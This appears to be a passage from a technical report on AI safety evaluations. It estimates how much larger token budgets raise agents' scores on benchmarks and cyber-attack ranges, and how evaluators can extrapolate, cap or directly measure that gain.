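The widest evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who gave six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, the same simple agent on five benchmarks. Each model ran every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its submitted answers were right and five without. They also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 short cyber tasks (up to 50 million tokens) and for five models on The Last Ones (up to 100 million tokens).

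The table shows the average gain between a typical published budget and the budget the team tested. The last column divides that gain by the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) by which the token budget increased.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per OOM of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
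| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro is close to exhausted. TerminalBench only looks that way in the fifth column because its budget rose by just 0.14 OOM. Per OOM, its scores were still climbing almost as fast as FrontierMath's.

The choice of starting budget also explains an apparent conflict with AISI, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two software benchmarks by about 25%. The paper measures gains from 7.3 and 16 million tokens, after most of that improvement has happened. The 25% is probably a relative increase. AISI's corresponding figure for Humanity's Last Exam is 22%, but the paper's average gain there was under 12 percentage points even from a much lower starting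 budget, so a gain of 22 points would not fit. With average scores of about 66% at the limit, a relative gain of 25% is about 13 points.

### Capping the ratio

In their plateau test, McFadyen and colleagues count growth as weak if it is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points in the last doubling.

An evaluator can use the same test to stop counting tokens that no longer help:

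counted r = log10(min(attacker's tokens, plateau) / evaluator's tokens)

The plateau is the budget after which every doubling adds less than 0.3 points. If the plateau is below the evaluator's limit, the counted r is zero.

Suppose an evaluator with a limit of 2.5 million tokens runs some tasks at 25 million. The score rises from 60.2% to 61.0% between 6.25 and 12.5 million tokens, then to 61.2% at 25 million. The slopes are 2.7 and 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so the plateau starts at 12.5 million. The counted r is 0.70 instead of 1.30, which lowers the margin from 0.91 to 0.49 OOM and the projected horizon from 8 hours to 4.2. These lower estimates are still a little high, because the calculation applies the full exchange rate all the way to the plateau, although the gains were already shrinking before it.

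For the attacker who makes a thousand attempts, this cap applies only to the 1.30 OOM that comes from longer runs, because a plateau in long runs is little evidence of how much a new attempt would help.

The cut-off can depend on very few successes. With five runs on each of 71 cyber tasks, one late success puts the slope at 0.9 points and two put it at 1.9. With ten runs on each of FrontierMath's 12 tasks, one late success gives a slope of 2.8. A model can therefore land on either side of the cut-off by luck.

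A cut-off in percentage points also suits high scores better than low ones. On a logistic curve with the illustrative slope of 1.5 per OOM of effective compute, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.03 OOM, while going from 1% to 2% corresponds to 0.47 OOM. If a tenfold increase in tokens produced that second gain, the growth would equal the cut-off, yet the exchange rate would be 0.47, close to the bottom of the published range. Setting the cut-off in log-odds is safer for dangerous tasks with low success rates.

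The test's most serious weakness is that a curve is also flat before a model starts to succeed. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who tested only for full completion at 2.5 million tokens would find a slope of zero and cap r at zero, even though the model might succeed with the attacker's larger budget. The test is informative only on tasks where the model has sometimes succeeded or the evaluator scores partial progress.

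### A domain without a visible plateau

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI scored the partial progress of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the 32-step corporate network range, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was roughly linear in the logarithm of tokens up to 100 million, with no plateau, and the operator needed no particular skill to get the extra performance. A second range, an attack on an industrial control system, remained much harder, with the most recent models averaging 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps.

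Steps are an uneven measure of progress, though. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours it then assigned to the whole range. Because the remaining steps take longer on average, a trend that is linear in steps would not be linear in expert hours.

McFadyen and colleagues, who reused data from the corporate range, found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. The team thinks Sonnet 4.5 probably did so because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. The second kind of plateau is a limit of the test, and an evaluator should not cap r because of it, since a longer range might show further gains.

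Gains can also slow without stopping. In *When Agents Slow Down*, four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but on a logarithmic scale their curves eventually bent downwards, so a straight line fitted to the early part would overestimate later gains.

### Does the attacker spend the tokens as the tests did?

Performance can plateau as a single run gets longer, yet still improve a lot when the tokens are split into several shorter runs. This was clearest on HealthBench, where longer runs added almost nothing, but when McFadyen and colleagues split 10 million tokens into ten runs of 1 million, the share of conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On TerminalBench, the same split raised the score from 66% to 72%.

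Part of the HealthBench gain is probably luck in the grading. A language model graded the answers, and compared with two stronger models, it scored 17% of submissions more than 0.20 too high and 18% more than 0.20 too low, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Counting the best of ten runs favors answers that the grader happened to overrate, so these errors don't cancel out as they would in an average, contrary to the team's argument. The similar gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, which could inflate a ten-run result by at most 0.5%.

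The total budget at which ten short runs overtake one long run was about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks, so an evaluator should not reuse a crossover measured on an older model.

*When Agents Slow Down* uses the gain from independent attempts as a yardstick for this choice, which is exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in budget. This is because, if ten attempts compete with one more of the same kind, the odds are 10 to 1 that the best of the eleven is among the ten, and Elo defines those odds as a 400-point gap. On tasks with a graded score, an evaluator can compare long runs with runs a tenth as long. If the long run wins fewer than ten times out of eleven, an attacker who can recognise the best result would do better with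 ten short runs.

Recognising the best result is often the hard part. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't. On FrontierMath the gains were almost the same, at 11.9 and 11.4 points. If the ratio from Humanity's Last Exam applied to the attacker's task, an exchange rate of 0.7 measured with feedback would fall to about 0.37 without it, and the projected horizon from 8 hours to about 4.

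Even the runs without feedback are scored generously, because a run counts as a success if any submitted answer was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The rate fell most on HealthBench, because models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. It didn't change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it. For tasks where an attacker can't check the outcome, an evaluator should therefore withhold feedback and score the model's final answer. Their small pilot suggests that having a second model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

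METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, quotes a 2024 study that found a similar limit for repeated sampling. Without an automatic way to check answers, common methods of choosing among samples stopped improving after several hundred samples. This caps the other part of r. If an attacker can't verify results and attempts stop helping after 300, a campaign of 1,000 attempts counts as 2.48 OOM instead of 3.00.

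METR's note describes two further mismatches that an evaluator can test. First, an agent may pace itself when it knows its budget. If a model told to finish within 2.5 million tokens works faster and scores higher than it does at that point in a longer run, a curve taken from one long run overstates the gain from extra tokens. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is. An evaluator could roughly estimate it by running ten or twenty tasks at both the short and long limits, telling the model the limit each time.

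The other mismatch is that tests normally give every task the same limit, while an attacker can abandon poor targets early and spend more on the rest. The modest attacker has 100 targets and an average of 50 million tokens for each. If half the targets look hopeless after 5 million tokens, the attacker has 95 million left for each of the others. For those, r rises from 1.30 to 1.58 and the central projection from 8 hours to 10.8. The evaluator can estimate this without new runs if it has a record of how early failing runs become recognisable.

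Tokens may not be the only cost either. *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* (Daruki, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rely on search tools. An agent given one longer run tends to use its tools shallowly, while parallel runs repeat the same tool calls and raise the cost, so the paper measures cost in tokens and tool calls together. In *Beyond Success Rate*, paid search tools also made up a material share of the cost of several runs. Where tools cost money, an evaluator should compute r from total spending.

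### Does the rate fit the model under test?

The past year's cyber trend, which AISI finds about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, allows a rough estimate of how quickly an exchange rate goes out of date. At the small budget, the yearly growth in doublings is the slope b times the yearly growth in effective compute. At the large budget it is 1.6 times that. The projection can keep up with the second trend only if s rises:

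rise in s per year = 0.6 × (OOM of effective compute per year) / r

= 0.6 × 1.18 / 1.30 = 0.54

The slope b drops out of the formula. At this pace, an exchange rate of 0.7 would become about 0.97 in six months. The rise can't have lasted long, because AISI's horizons of 2 and 14 hours imply a rate of 0.98, and extending the rise back two years from there would give a rate below zero. A recent change fits AISI's earlier observation that, until about November 2025, extra budget rarely altered results because many models got stuck quickly.

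McFadyen and colleagues estimate that, for AISI's short cyber tasks of average difficulty, the share a model could solve at least twice in five runs rose by 49 percentage points from the oldest to the newest model. On tasks that a model could solve, the newest needed only about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. A newer model therefore gets further with the same 2.5 million tokens, but it also begins to solve harder tasks that need more tokens, and only this second effect worsens the evaluator's shortfall.

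The rate does not rise on every benchmark. The team ranked models by release date and by how steeply their scores rose with extra tokens once they had begun to succeed. The two rankings matched almost perfectly on the cyber tasks (a Kendall correlation of 0.94) and fairly well on FrontierMath and TerminalBench (0.60), but were almost unrelated on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each correlation comes from only six to ten models, so these results are a rough guide. They suggest that an evaluator should expect the rate to rise with newer models on long agentic tasks, but can keep it unchanged for question answering.

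A conversion rate for attack may also be wrong for defence. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the defensive benchmark BOTS v1 with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. The paper also warns against a false plateau on offensive tasks. Replaying a finished DeepSeek V4 Pro run on Cybench at lower budgets showed almost no gain from a larger budget, but the original run had a low limit, so there was little to replay. An evaluator who borrows a rate near zero should first check how far the underlying runs went.

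The surest way to check the conversion is to run the model under test on a sample of relevant tasks at two token budgets, but doing so already measures directly how much the extra tokens help.

### When training compute cancels out

When s and b come from the same tasks, the gain per OOM of training compute (t) cancels, and the projected gain is the gain per OOM of tokens (h) times r. With AISI's measured h of 2.16 doublings, the projection for 50 million tokens is 14 hours whatever the value of t. The evaluator can therefore skip the scaling curve and avoid any error in it.

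The detour matters when the two measurements come from different tasks. Suppose the rate comes from benchmark A and the scaling curve from the attacker's kind of task, B. The projected gain is then:

h_A × (b_B / t_A) × r

The fraction in the middle converts gains on A into gains on B. Using it means assuming that if B responds twice as strongly as A to training compute, B also responds twice as strongly to extra tokens. That may be reasonable for two sets of hacking tasks. It fails for SWE-Bench Pro, where newer models generally score higher but doubling an already large token budget adds almost nothing. Converting gains from FrontierMath to SWE-Bench Pro this way would therefore overstate the gain from extra tokens.

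The conversion is therefore worth using in a few situations. One is when nobody has run the attacker's kind of task at a large budget, because the test environment can't support long runs or the evaluator has no time before a release. Another is when a developer has a good scaling curve for the dangerous domain from its own family of models, but knows the value of extra tokens only from public benchmarks. In both cases the rate comes from another domain, so the uncertainty in s should include the chance that the two domains respond differently.

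The conversion is also needed when a policy sets a buffer in OOM of effective compute, even if the evaluator has measured the gain from tokens directly. Dividing AISI's 2.81 doublings by a slope of 2.2 doublings per OOM gives a margin of 1.28 OOM. Slopes of 2.5 and 1.5 give 1.12 and 1.87 OOM. A developer whose forecast puts a threshold 1.2 OOM away would conclude that the central estimate of 0.91 leaves some room, but that the 1.28 based on the measured gain leaves none. Legal thresholds in training compute raise the same question, and the plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found in public benchmark runs are a reason to think such thresholds can still work when inference is cheap.

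An evaluator can express the shortfall as time without converting it to compute. AISI's February trend is 2.55 doublings a year, so 2.81 doublings equal about 13 months of progress at the evaluator's budget.

### Running part of the test at the larger budget

Cost is rarely a good reason to avoid direct measurement in cybersecurity. At AISI's average of $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, 20 tasks with five runs each cost about $1,000. That is a small expense for a developer deciding whether to delay a release, and so is the $3,550 for the full suite.

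Other domains are more expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one run of a frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 before caching. Five repeats would cost about $14,000, or about $280,000 with 20 times as many tokens if cost rose in proportion. In a comparison the article describes, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent configurations. The choice of agent can therefore change the cost more than the 20-fold gap between the evaluator's and the attacker's budgets.

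AISI built a tool called optstop, described in *Optimal stopping*, to reduce the number of runs. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. AISI acknowledges that the reduction would be smaller for a test with only five runs per task. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a safety test may be meant to find a single rare success.

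Rerunning only the tasks that the model failed at 2.5 million tokens saves money, but some of those failures were bad luck, and a second try might succeed within the same budget. The evaluator should record how many tokens each new success took and credit the larger budget only with those that took more than 2.5 million. Rerunning a random sample of tasks avoids this problem but spends more on tasks the model can already do.

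If even a sample is too expensive at the attacker's budget, the evaluator can extrapolate the token curve from cheaper runs. AISI and Irregular suggested this as a possible method. It is difficult because the shape of the curve varies. METR's note describes two common patterns, one in which each OOM of tokens adds the same number of points to the score, and a power law, in which each OOM multiplies the score by the same factor. METR also notes that there may be no consistent relationship.

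An illustrative model succeeds 20% of the time with 1 million tokens and 26% with 2.5 million. The table extends these two results using three curve shapes.

| Shape of the curve | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log tokens | 35% | 46% | 61% |
| Logistic in log tokens | 37% | 52% | 72% |
| Power law | 39% | 61% | 119% |

At 50 million tokens the projections differ by 15 points. At 10 million the three shapes are only 4 points apart, and 100 runs have a standard error of about 5 points, so measuring there would barely help to choose between them. The evaluator would have to test at close to the attacker's budget to find out which shape is right.

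A smooth average is also hard to extend because, as Jorgensen and colleagues found, it is made up of tasks that switch from unsolved to solved at different budgets. A task that a model has never solved gives no direct evidence of the budget at which it would be solved. In AISI's tests, about 8% of tasks were first solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. Someone forecasting from runs of up to 10 million tokens would have had to predict those successes without having seen any on the same tasks, and the forecast would depend on how many long tasks the designers happened to include.

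*Item Response Scaling Laws* uses a statistical method that estimates one ability value for a model from easier questions, then forecasts how its scores on harder questions will rise with repeated attempts. The forecasts closely matched the measured curves, and when queries were limited, they were more reliable than fitting each curve separately. For a safety evaluator, the method is limited because it covers repeated attempts, while the margin mostly concerns longer ones. The paper also excludes questions with extremely low success rates because they don't help tell models apart, and the dangerous tasks in an evaluation are likely to have such low rates.

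AISI is working on forecasting and also wants to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model reach harder tasks. Until it publishes a forecasting method, an evaluator can test any proposed method on an older model that has complete runs at 50 million tokens, by forecasting from the first 2.5 million tokens and comparing the result with the full runs. On cyber tasks, the forecast for a new model will probably be too low, because newer models gain more from long runs than the older model used in the test.

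No direct measurement is available beyond the largest budget anyone has run, and the published exchange rates are extrapolations there too. An evaluator can still measure as far as possible and convert only the rest. Suppose the evaluator has measured a horizon of 14 hours at 50 million tokens and worries about an attacker with 228 million, the 95th percentile in the example. Only the last 0.66 OOM needs an estimate, compared with 1.96 OOM from the original limit of 2.5 million. The central inputs give a horizon of 28 hours at 228 million tokens, and continuing at the measured 2.16 doublings per OOM gives 38. The effect of errors in s and b is proportional to the number of OOMs being converted, so measuring up to 50 million tokens first cuts it to a third.
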